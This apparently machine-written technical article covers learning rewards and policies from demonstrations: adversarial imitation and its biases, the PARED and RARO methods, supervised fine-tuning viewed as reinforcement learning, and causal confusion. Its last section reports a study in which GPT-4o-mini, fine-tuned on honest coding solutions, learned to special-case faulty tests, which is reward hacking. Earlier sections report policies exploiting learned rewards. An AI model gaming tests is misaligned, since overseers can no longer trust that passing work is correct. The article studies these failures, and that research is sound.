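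Removing noise is therefore a good reason to discard the worst third of the crawl, but a much weaker reason to keep only the top few percent, because at that cutoff the choice of exemplars decides which good pages survive. UltraFineWeb's developers chose exemplars by measured training gains, which replaces one person's judgment with whatever raises scores on the chosen benchmarks. Before training, developers could check whether a filter favors some groups of authors by scoring good writing from many kinds of authors, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the school newspapers, and counting how much of each group's work would pass the cutoff.

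## Rewards learned by telling demonstrations from a model's own outputs

Adversarial imitation trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's own outputs, and the classifier supplies the policy's reward. Those outputs change throughout training, unlike the fixed crawl that a web filter compares with its exemplars. Engineers developed the method for robots and simulated bodies, and several groups have since applied it to language models.

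The reward is supposed to capture what made the demonstrations good. But even unlimited demonstrations leave that partly open.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named its main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many different rewards make the same behavior optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstrations. To choose among the rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That preference comes from the algorithm's designers, since the data fit the other rewards equally well.

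Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards unlimited demonstrations cannot tell apart. In their setting, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, arrives in state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero where episodes end. Demonstrations cannot distinguish $R$ from

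$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The extra terms cancel over a whole episode, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. The agent cannot change that term, so the best actions stay the same.

Chance outcomes add another ambiguity. Suppose half of the customers who get a refund stay with the company and half leave. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 when the customer stays and 0 when the customer leaves. A system that maximizes average reward behaves the same way under both, so observers can't tell from its behavior which reward it has. Perfect demonstrators add even more ambiguity, because they show which action is best but not by how much. Demonstrators who make minor mistakes more often than serious ones reveal more about how much better one action is than another.

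This ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only to find the best policy in the same environment. But suppose the company improves its product, and 90% of refunded customers now stay. The first reward still averages 1 and the second now averages 1.8, so the best action may depend on which reward is used. Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result: a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can give an action any average value if that action's outcome probabilities differ between training and use. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

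Demonstrations from several environments narrow down which rewards could explain them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied demonstrators who randomize their actions in a particular way. If such a demonstrator acts on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, the behavior determines that reward up to a constant. The company's 200 answers lack this variation because they all come from one team working under one set of rules.

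### The adversarial loop

In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies the demonstrator's behavior without trying to recover the true reward. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its actions.
2. Train a discriminator $D$ to output the probability that a recorded step came from a demonstration and not from the policy.
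3. Convert $D$ into a reward that is higher for steps resembling demonstrations.
4. Improve the policy with reinforcement learning on that reward, then start again.

The best discriminator is still $D = \rho/(1+\rho)$, but the contrast distribution in the density ratio $\rho = p/\pi$ is now the policy $\pi$. Ideally, the loop ends when the policy produces each output as often as the demonstrator does, so that $\rho$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere.

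Researchers use several formulas in step 3:

| Reward | In terms of $\rho$ | Possible signs | Value at $D = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+\rho)$ | Never negative | 0.69 |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+1/\rho)$ | Never positive | −0.69 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | $\log\rho$ | Either | 0 |

The average of $\log\rho$ over the policy's own outputs is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses this to compare adversarial imitation with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. SFT penalizes a policy for giving low probability to anything in the demonstrations, so the policy spreads its probability to cover them all. Adversarial imitation penalizes a policy for producing what the demonstrations lack, so the policy tends to concentrate on their most common patterns. A policy that could match $p$ exactly would do so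 under either objective. But if a fifth of the company's exemplars were informal and the model was too small to imitate both styles, SFT might blend the two, while adversarial imitation might drop the informal one.

All three rewards increase with $\rho$, so they rank individual steps the same way. Their signs matter when the policy can affect the number of steps.

### Rewards that depend on the number of steps

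Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that GAIL and its successors implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Suppose the company's system talks with customers turn by turn, and the discriminator has learned nothing, so $D$ is always 0.5. The reward formula then gives the system a preference for longer or shorter conversations that doesn't come from the exemplars. With $-\log(1-D)$, every turn earns 0.69, so a ten-turn conversation earns 6.9 and a three-turn one 2.1, and the system gets the most reward by prolonging the conversation indefinitely. With $\log D$, every turn earns −0.69, so the system gets the most reward by ending the conversation at once.

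Training the discriminator does not remove the bias. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, an agent can move from state 1 to state 2, and from there either back to state 1 or on to the goal. The demonstrator goes straight to the goal. Another policy goes back once before finishing. The best discriminator for telling these two apart gives the following rewards (with natural logarithms):

| Step | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
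|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 to the goal | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrator's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more even though the discriminator identifies the backward step with certainty, because that step carries no penalty and lets the agent collect 0.69 again.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator's output with a constant 0.5. The robot received no information from demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's reward and outperformed a policy trained by direct imitation. The formula already rewarded the robot for staying upright, which is most of the task.

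A reward that can take either sign does not solve the problem. Early in training, the policy still imitates poorly and the discriminator easily recognizes its steps, so the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ is mostly negative. Agents then often learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

The repair is to learn a reward for having finished. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial end state that the agent enters when an episode is over and never leaves. The discriminator sees this state in both the demonstrations and the policy's recordings, so it can learn whether demonstrators tend to reach it. If $r_{\text{end}}$ is the learned reward for one step in the end state, finishing an episode adds a total of

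$$r_{\text{end}}\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots)$$

to the reward for the last real step.

If $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, the end state also earns 0.69 per step. Finishing and continuing then have the same total value, about 69 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach for or push a block in as few steps as possible. With $-\log(1-D)$ and no reward for the end state, the arm failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. With their complete method, which includes the learned end-state reward, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

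### Discriminators that rely on the background

Irrelevant differences between the demonstrations and the policy's outputs can also shape the reward. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. When the task was to lift a red block, a strengthened version of GAIL scored about 165 out of a possible 200. With two more blocks on the table, it scored about 30.

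The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. It classified any episode that began with a different arrangement as the robot's own, however well the robot lifted the red block. Żołna and colleagues tested this by starting the robot's training episodes from the demonstrators' arrangements, and the same method did much better. Limiting the discriminator's flexibility in general cannot prevent the problem, because the discriminator needs to locate blocks to recognize a successful lift.

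The problem gets worse as the policy improves. At first, the discriminator can tell the robot from the demonstrators because the robot fumbles the task. Once the robot lifts the block reliably, only irrelevant differences remain, and training pushes the discriminator to rely on those. The robot cannot remove a difference in the starting positions, so the reward no longer helps it improve. When the researchers scored 25 new human demonstrations, the discriminator classified them as the robot's.

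The remedy uses two sets of images that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done much. Whenever the discriminator can tell the demonstrators' opening frames from the robot's, training reverses its objective on those frames until it no longer can. This raised the score with the extra blocks to about 180. It also worked when the demonstrators' gripper was a different color from the robot's. The method still needed random changes to the images' brightness, cropping and rotation. Without them, the score with the extra blocks fell to about 10.

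The company could do something similar with greetings and sign-offs. If the discriminator can recognize an approved answer from "Dear customer" alone, it is relying on a cue unrelated to solving the problem. But someone has to decide which parts of an answer are irrelevant. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance (2023)* warns that a policy trained on spurious cues may converge to states that do not correspond to meaningful behavior.

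### Treating the policy's outputs as unlabeled

GAIL labels everything the policy does as negative, including its successes. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) consider this the more basic mistake. They treat demonstrations as successes and the policy's outputs as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Their discriminator minimizes the non-negative positive-unlabeled (PU) risk, which accounts for the successes among the unlabeled outputs.

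When a simulated arm had to lift a banana-shaped object, the PU version learned faster than a heavily regularized GAIL and came close to the expert. It also did far better than GAIL at stacking two cubes, but fell short of the expert. Xu and Denil then tested both discriminators on expert recordings not used in training. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of them as expert behavior, while the PU discriminator continued to classify all of them correctly. As the policy improved, the PU discriminator also classified more of the policy's own attempts as successes.

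The share of successes in the unlabeled data, $\alpha$, rises as the policy learns, but Xu and Denil kept their estimate of it fixed. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The discriminator classified almost everything as failure when the estimate was much lower, and almost everything as success when it was much higher.

The PU risk assumes that the demonstrations are typical of all successes, so the discriminator may still reject a good method that no demonstrator used. Xu and Denil acknowledge that their objective only encourages the discriminator to accept a certain proportion of the policy's outputs. Which outputs it accepts depends on its built-in tendencies.

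The same idea works when a policy has to learn from old recordings without practicing. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples with Possibly Incomplete Trajectories* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) used one expert recording and a large mixed collection of 200 more expert recordings and a million steps of random movement. A first PU classifier picked out the 80% of recordings that looked least expert, and a second classifier used these as fairly safe negatives. The policy then imitated the mixed collection, giving more weight to actions that led toward expert-like states. The results were not sensitive to the assumed share of positives.

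### Reward models without enough failures

A robot's reward can also come from a model trained in advance on scored recordings. Xu and Denil trained such models on camera images from every stage of learning, from random movement to expert performance. New policies still reached states that the models scored too highly. For example, a simulated walker held a walking pose without moving. In a lifting task, an arm dropped a banana while its gripper was out of the camera's view and still received a high predicted reward. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of every object.

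Xu and Denil added a PU discriminator that estimates whether a state resembles those the reward model was trained on. If it doesn't, the robot receives no reward. In the lifting task, the reward now dropped to zero as soon as the gripper left the image, and the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. A discriminator that treated all of the robot's experience as negative rejected too many states.

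These reward models had at least been trained on failed attempts. A model trained only on successful lifts would have no example of a dropped banana, so its score for one would depend on how it extrapolated. Engineers could make failures from the successful recordings, for example by cutting each one off before the banana leaves the tray. The reward model would then have to use the lift itself to separate the two groups. But none of these shortened recordings would show a hidden gripper, so the model might still score that case highly. Xu and Denil suggest a further risk estimate that combines successes, known failures and unlabeled attempts, but they did not test it.

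### When authorship gives the answer away

For language models, the writer's identity can have the same effect as the extra blocks. If people or a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, a discriminator can often recognize them by habits of phrasing unrelated to quality.

Sun and van der Schaar reduce this problem by comparing outputs from two versions of the same model. They fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, then train a discriminator with the fine-tuned model's outputs as positives and the original model's outputs as negatives. They train the discriminator only once and use it to choose among several answers from the fine-tuned model.

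This does not remove incidental features that fine-tuning has copied. If fine-tuning on the company's 200 answers mainly made the model wordier and more formal, length and formality would be the clearest differences between its outputs and the original model's. The discriminator would then give the highest scores to the longest and most formal of the fine-tuned model's answers.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, provide some evidence of how much authorship can matter. Despite the title, their demonstrations were written by a language model, GPT-5.1, which they asked to answer questions for either an adult or a child. They then trained discriminators to tell these answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. On new examples, a demonstration outscored one of the smaller model's answers 87.5% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets,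 one with these instructions and one without, the figure fell to 67.6%. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from differences between the two models, though some of those may be differences in quality.

The discriminators were also only modestly useful for choosing answers. Wiliński and colleagues used them to pick the best of 16 answers that GPT-OSS-20B gave to each question. Another language model preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in 58.2% of the comparisons that produced a clear winner. All 16 answers came from the same model, so cues about an answer's source no longer helped. The answers were also often very similar, which left few differences in quality to detect.

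### PARED and the preference for length

Wiliński and colleagues call their method PARED, for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. It limits the discriminator to eight named features of each answer:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from the language model Gemma 3 27B
- the proportions of five topics, which a standard word-count method finds automatically
- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048

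The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is $\log D$, given once for the whole answer, so the per-step bias does not arise. The fitted weights show which features raise the reward.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, using 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1. They fitted a separate discriminator for each audience. To measure quality, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each trained model's answers with the original Qwen model's on 400 new questions per audience, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They excluded comparisons in which the order changed the verdict. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model won 79.0% of the remaining comparisons.

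They then trained this fine-tuned model further against a discriminator that they had fitted once and frozen. The discriminator had positive weights on length (2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children) and on the square of length (2.75 and 0.88). During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features, that increase raises the discriminator's odds that an answer is a demonstration by a factor of about 11 for adults and 8 for children. The two length terms also keep rising past the length of the longest demonstration. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the growth.

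The discriminator's AUC, here the chance that a random demonstration scores above a random answer from the model, fell to 0.076. The reward therefore ranked the model's overlong answers above the demonstrations more than 90% of the time. The trained model's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, down from 79.0% before this training began.

The main version of PARED refits the discriminator throughout training on a mixture that gives half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's recent answers with matching demonstrations. If the policy starts to write overlong answers, these enter the contrast set, and excessive length becomes evidence against an answer. With refitting, answers averaged 648 tokens at the end of training, the AUC stayed near 0.54 and the win rate was 85.8%. In a direct comparison, the refitted version beat the frozen one 84.2% of the time.

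To check that length was responsible, Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment without that feature. These are the win rates against the original model:

| Starting model | Features | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original | Eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original | Seven, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

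Without length, refitting made little difference. The large increase in length appeared only when training started from the fine-tuned model, so a positive weight on length does not always make answers much longer. The researchers judged the seven-feature and eight-feature models in separate batches, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than comparisons within each. Still, there is no sign that including length improved the answers much.

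Inspecting the weights was useful here because length was one of the eight features. Since the reward uses only its chosen features, PARED cannot learn anything they don't measure. If the company used these eight, a wrong refund deadline would affect the reward only if it changed the helpfulness score.

The learned weights are not always better than a simple formula. When the researchers rewarded the fine-tuned Qwen model with the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, it won 73.8% of comparisons, compared with 85.8% for PARED. With another small model, Gemma 3 4B, the plain average won 75.9% and PARED won 61.8%.

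A closer overall match to the demonstrations does not explain Qwen's higher win rate either. Fine-tuning had already brought the model's features close to those of the demonstrations, and training with PARED then roughly tripled the measured distance. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a single language model judged quality, and that part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences in style or length. They tested only two model families and one set of features, and their error margins do not cover variation between training runs. They also warn that a policy can still exploit a reward even when the reward keeps changing.

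### Pairs, averages and verifiers

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model as both the policy and a critic, which serves as the discriminator. Their method, RARO, gives the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. The critic reasons about them, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. It earns a reward for picking correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer. Both can earn a partial reward for a tie.

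Once the policy's answers match the expert's, a critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess which of them wrote it, so the policy's reward becomes random noise. Cai and colleagues found that this made training unstable. Letting the critic declare a tie solves the problem, because equally good answers then get the same reward.

RARO beat other methods that use no automatic checker by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 on harder mathematics. In poetry, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher, as judged by GPT-5. Comparing answers to the same question removes cues that depend only on the question, such as its topic. But a habit shared by all the expert answers would still identify the expert, and the critic could reward the policy for copying that habit.

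Another approach does without a discriminator and matches average features. Let $\phi(y)$ be a list of features of answer $y$. In its simplest form, feature matching gives the reward

$$r(y) = \phi(y)\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]\big)$$

If length is the only feature and the policy's answers are shorter than the demonstrations on average, longer answers get a higher reward. Once the policy's answers become longer than the demonstrations on average, the bracket changes sign and longer answers get a lower reward. PARED's frozen discriminator had no such correction. But the average lengths can match even when individual answers don't, for example if half are far too short and half far too long.

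*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method called energy-based fine-tuning, in which the features are a frozen language model's internal activations. On coding and translation, the method was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning and about as accurate as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. A property of the output that those activations barely represent would have almost no effect on the reward, so a model could get it wrong and lose little reward.

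Developers can combine demonstrations with a checker where one exists. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Wiliński and colleagues describe a method that applies a discriminator's score only to outputs that have passed the checker. A wrong answer then cannot earn reward by resembling the demonstrations, but the discriminator still affects which correct answers the policy learns to prefer. Discriminators given whole stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those given summarized features were more stable.

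## Imitating approved demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the language model to write the approved answers itself, without a discriminator. The supervisors approved each of the 200 answers as a whole, but SFT trains the model token by token to copy everything in them.

### The likelihood objective

For a question $x$ and an approved answer $y^*$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

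$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Every token contributes one term, and every term has the same coefficient.

Suppose a supervisor approved an answer because it gave the correct refund deadline, 30 days. The answer also opens with "Dear", although the model usually writes "Hi". If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.5 and "Dear" a probability of 0.1, the deadline adds 0.69 to the loss and the greeting adds 2.30. A training step raises the model's raw score for each token in the approved answer in proportion to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that token. This is 0.5 for the deadline and 0.9 for the greeting. The greeting's score rises more because the model gave it a lower probability, regardless of whether the supervisor liked the greeting.

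*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward fixed at 1 and no baseline. A baseline is an expected score subtracted from the reward so that only better-than-expected answers become more likely. The paper objects that answers the model has already mastered get the same coefficient as answers it cannot yet produce. The coefficients are the same, but the gradient shrinks toward zero as $\pi$, the probability the model assigns to a token, approaches 1, so mastered tokens have little influence.

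The comparison with reinforcement learning also shows what SFT rewards. As *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out, SFT averages its gradient over the exemplars, while reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers and weights each by its reward. Rewriting the first average in the form of the second gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\big[\rho(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

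So SFT behaves like reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the density ratio that a discriminator estimates. This ratio is largest for approved answers that the model would hardly ever write.

One remedy, called DFT, multiplies each token's term by the model's current probability for that token. In the example, the push on the greeting falls to 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) and the push on the deadline to 0.25, so the deadline now has more influence. But if the probabilities of "Dear" and "30" were swapped, the same change would favor the greeting. DFT shifts weight from less probable tokens to more probable ones, and a token's probability doesn't reliably show whether it was the reason for approval.

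### Copying a correlate of the right action

In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a case in which giving an imitator more information makes it perform worse. Two policies learn to drive from recordings of the same human driver. One policy's input includes the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other's includes only the road.

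The first policy can predict the driver's braking very well from the brake light alone, so it can largely ignore pedestrians. When it controls the car, however, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the policy keeps driving. The second policy, without the light, has to predict braking from its causes on the road, and it drives better. De Haan and colleagues called the first policy's mistake causal confusion.

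More recordings of the same kind don't help, because in all of them the light comes on when the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy that could use different subsets of its inputs. They then chose among the subsets by running the policy and measuring its reward, or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods add information that the demonstrations lack.

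An imitator could avoid the problem by acting only in situations identical to one in the recordings. Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider this rule in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* but reject it for complex environments, where the same state almost never occurs twice. If the environment changes over time, an action that was safe in one state may not be safe when that state recurs. A useful imitator therefore has to treat some situations as alike, so it must decide which features to ignore.

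The company could accidentally recreate the dashboard light problem. Suppose its ticketing software adds the tag "refund granted" after an agent grants a refund, and the exported conversations show the tag above the agent's answer. A model trained on them can learn to grant refunds whenever the tag is present. Live tickets don't have the tag yet, so the model may refuse refunds that customers are owed. Its loss on held-out examples would still be low, because those have the tag too. The company can prevent this by removing every field that its software fills in after the decision.

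### Facts the model does not know

Sometimes the demonstrator has information that the imitator lacks. A customer service agent who writes "your parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday" has looked it up. If the training data leave out the shipping record, the model cannot work out the day, but it still lowers its loss by giving "Tuesday" a higher probability. The most general way to lower the loss on many such answers is to name a plausible day with confidence, so the model learns to guess even though the statements the supervisors approved were true.

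In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested a related effect by sorting fine-tuning questions according to whether a model already knew the answers. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar ones, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before training. Stopping training before it had learned most of the unfamiliar facts reduced these mistakes.

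The company could add the shipping record to each prompt, so that the model learns to read the date instead of inventing one. Where no record exists, the company could supply answers that offer to check, and make them about as common in the training data as they should be in use.

### Filtering as reinforcement learning

The supervisors' selection can itself count as a reward. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if they would approve answer $y$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the answers they reviewed. Reinforcement learning would maximize $J(\pi)$, the share of the new policy's answers that win approval. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on the approved answers maximizes a lower bound on this quantity. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$,

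$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}R(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mu}\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right]$$

Training can change only one term on the right-hand side, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[R(y)\log\pi(y)]$, the log-likelihood of the approved answers. The two sides are equal when $\pi$ and $\mu$ agree on those answers, because $u = 1 + \log u$ only at $u = 1$. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the policy that supplied the data.

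Suppose the old policy wrote good long answers 20% of the time, good short answers 20% of the time, and bad answers the other 60%. The supervisors approved every good answer.

| New policy | True approval rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old one | 40% | 40% |
| Good answers only, half of them long | 100% | 77% |
| Good answers only, 90% of them long | 100% | 56% |
| Good answers only, all long | 100% | Minus infinity |

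The last three policies earn the same reward, but SFT favors the even mix because the approved answers were evenly mixed. If 90% of the approved answers had been long, the bound would be 77% for a policy that writes 90% long answers and 62% for the even mix. Reinforcement learning on approval rewards the two equally, so the preference for length comes entirely from the gap between the bound and the true objective.

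The bound is also loosest when the old policy rarely gives good answers, which is when improvement matters most. If only 1% of the old policy's answers are good, the bound for a new policy that gives only good answers is at most 5.6%, even though its actual rate is 100%.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the lower bound on reward that ordinary fine-tuning maximizes by weighting each approved answer according to how much more probable it is under the new policy than under a reference policy. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested the method with the weights limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. An answer the model has come to favor can therefore count up to nine times as much as one it has moved away from. The weighting could just as easily strengthen a drift toward long answers as a drift toward correct ones.

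The derivation takes $R$ as given. If supervisors approve good formal replies four times as often as good informal ones, formality itself raises $R$, and a tighter bound would only make the system pursue formality more efficiently.

Engineers have a practical reason to filter out failures instead of training against them. An objective that subtracts the log-likelihood of bad answers can increase without limit as those answers become less probable, and pursuing it can wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing the bad answers gives the objective an upper bound. But filtering also keeps the policy close to whatever produced the data, so engineers can make only limited progress before they have to sample new answers and filter again.

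### Correct answers, incorrect answers or both

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on their correct solutions, only on their incorrect ones, or on both. In repeated rounds of training, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. An automatic checker gave each solution +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was incorrect, and every token in a solution received the same reward.

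The researchers then measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts solved a new problem. A high score with one attempt means the model is accurate, while a high score with 256 means it can still find a solution, even if it rarely does.

| Training signal | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
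| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (the PPO algorithm) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on correct solutions alone raised accuracy but narrowed what the model could do. On MATH, the untrained model outperformed the trained one with as few as four attempts per problem. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less certain because the exam has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

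The way training updates token scores helps explain the narrowing. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a correct solution raises the raw score of each token $y$ in it in proportion to $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ and lowers the score of every other token $v$ in proportion to $\pi_v\pi_y$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. An incorrect solution does the opposite. Suppose the customer-service model opens with "Dear" 60% of the time, "Hi" 30% and "Hello" 10%. An approved answer that begins with "Dear" changes the three scores by +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, so the score for "Hi" falls even though nobody has rejected an answer that used it. A rejected answer that begins with "Dear" changes them by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, which preserves the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities.

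When training penalizes a rejected answer, it also penalizes the answer's greeting, even if the greeting had nothing to do with the rejection. But if "Dear" is equally common in good and bad answers, and the rewards in a batch average zero, its gains from good answers and losses from bad ones cancel on average. When a model trains only on one team's approved answers, no bad answers offset the push toward the team's greeting, so the push continues until the model uses the greeting as often as the team does.

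Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, switching off the mode that lets it reason at length before answering. Penalizing incorrect solutions brought it to 94.0% on MATH with one attempt, close to the 94.5% it gets with the mode on. Training on correct solutions alone did not improve it. Both models were already good at mathematics, and penalizing errors can only redistribute probability among answers a model already had a reasonable chance of producing.

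*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that training on correct samples alone quickly reduces diversity. However, it found that training on only correct or only incorrect samples damages reasoning, and that the damage grows as training continues. Zhu and colleagues' results for incorrect solutions may therefore not carry over to other models and longer training. Correct-only training also had the unrequested side effect of shortening responses, while incorrect-only training lengthened them. According to the paper, responses became shorter because rewarding successful solutions implicitly penalizes extra reasoning steps.

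A solution can also contain an irrelevant calculation, or two errors that cancel, and still pass a checker that tests only the final answer. In 2024 Amrith Setlur and colleagues found that training a model on its own correct solutions can reinforce such steps, to the point where more data brings no improvement or makes the model worse. Adding incorrect solutions, and using them to identify which steps helped, was about as effective as using eight times as much correct data.

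The choice of incorrect answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random errors, and it describes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

### Honest answers that taught a model to game tests

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked whether a model can learn to cheat from examples in which every final answer is honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to special-case the faulty one by recognizing its input and returning the wrong output. They counted this as a hack.

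They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They generated solutions with an instruction that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. Under this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with the help of another language model. Azarbal also checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the other model had missed. This left 146 examples.
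3. They deleted the instruction, so that each honest solution seemed to answer a neutral request.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The model hacked significantly more often than before. A copy trained on the honest solutions with the original instruction kept hacked less often, as one would expect.

Azarbal and colleagues report that training on the honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. A commenter called this comparison misleading because the model trained on hacks still had the instruction in its training prompts, so it could learn to hack when told to rather than in general. The objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't affect the finding that hacking rose above its starting level.

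The proposed cause is the reasoning before each program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers. It considered adding a special condition to get around the incorrect test, then wrote the correct one-line program. SFT rewarded every token of that reasoning, which was much longer than the program.

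A perfect imitator of these examples would think about the tests but never hack, since no example ends in a hack. The real model evidently learned the habit of thinking about the tests better than the habit of not hacking. One commenter suggested that the model had weaker prior habits about how to reason than about which answer to give, so training changed its reasoning more, and its answers then followed from the new reasoning.

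The examples might also have passed on the tendency to hack in some way unrelated to their meaning. This effect, called subliminal learning, is strongest between copies of the same model. To check for it, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Still, every model hacked more after training on examples without the instruction than after training on examples with it, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

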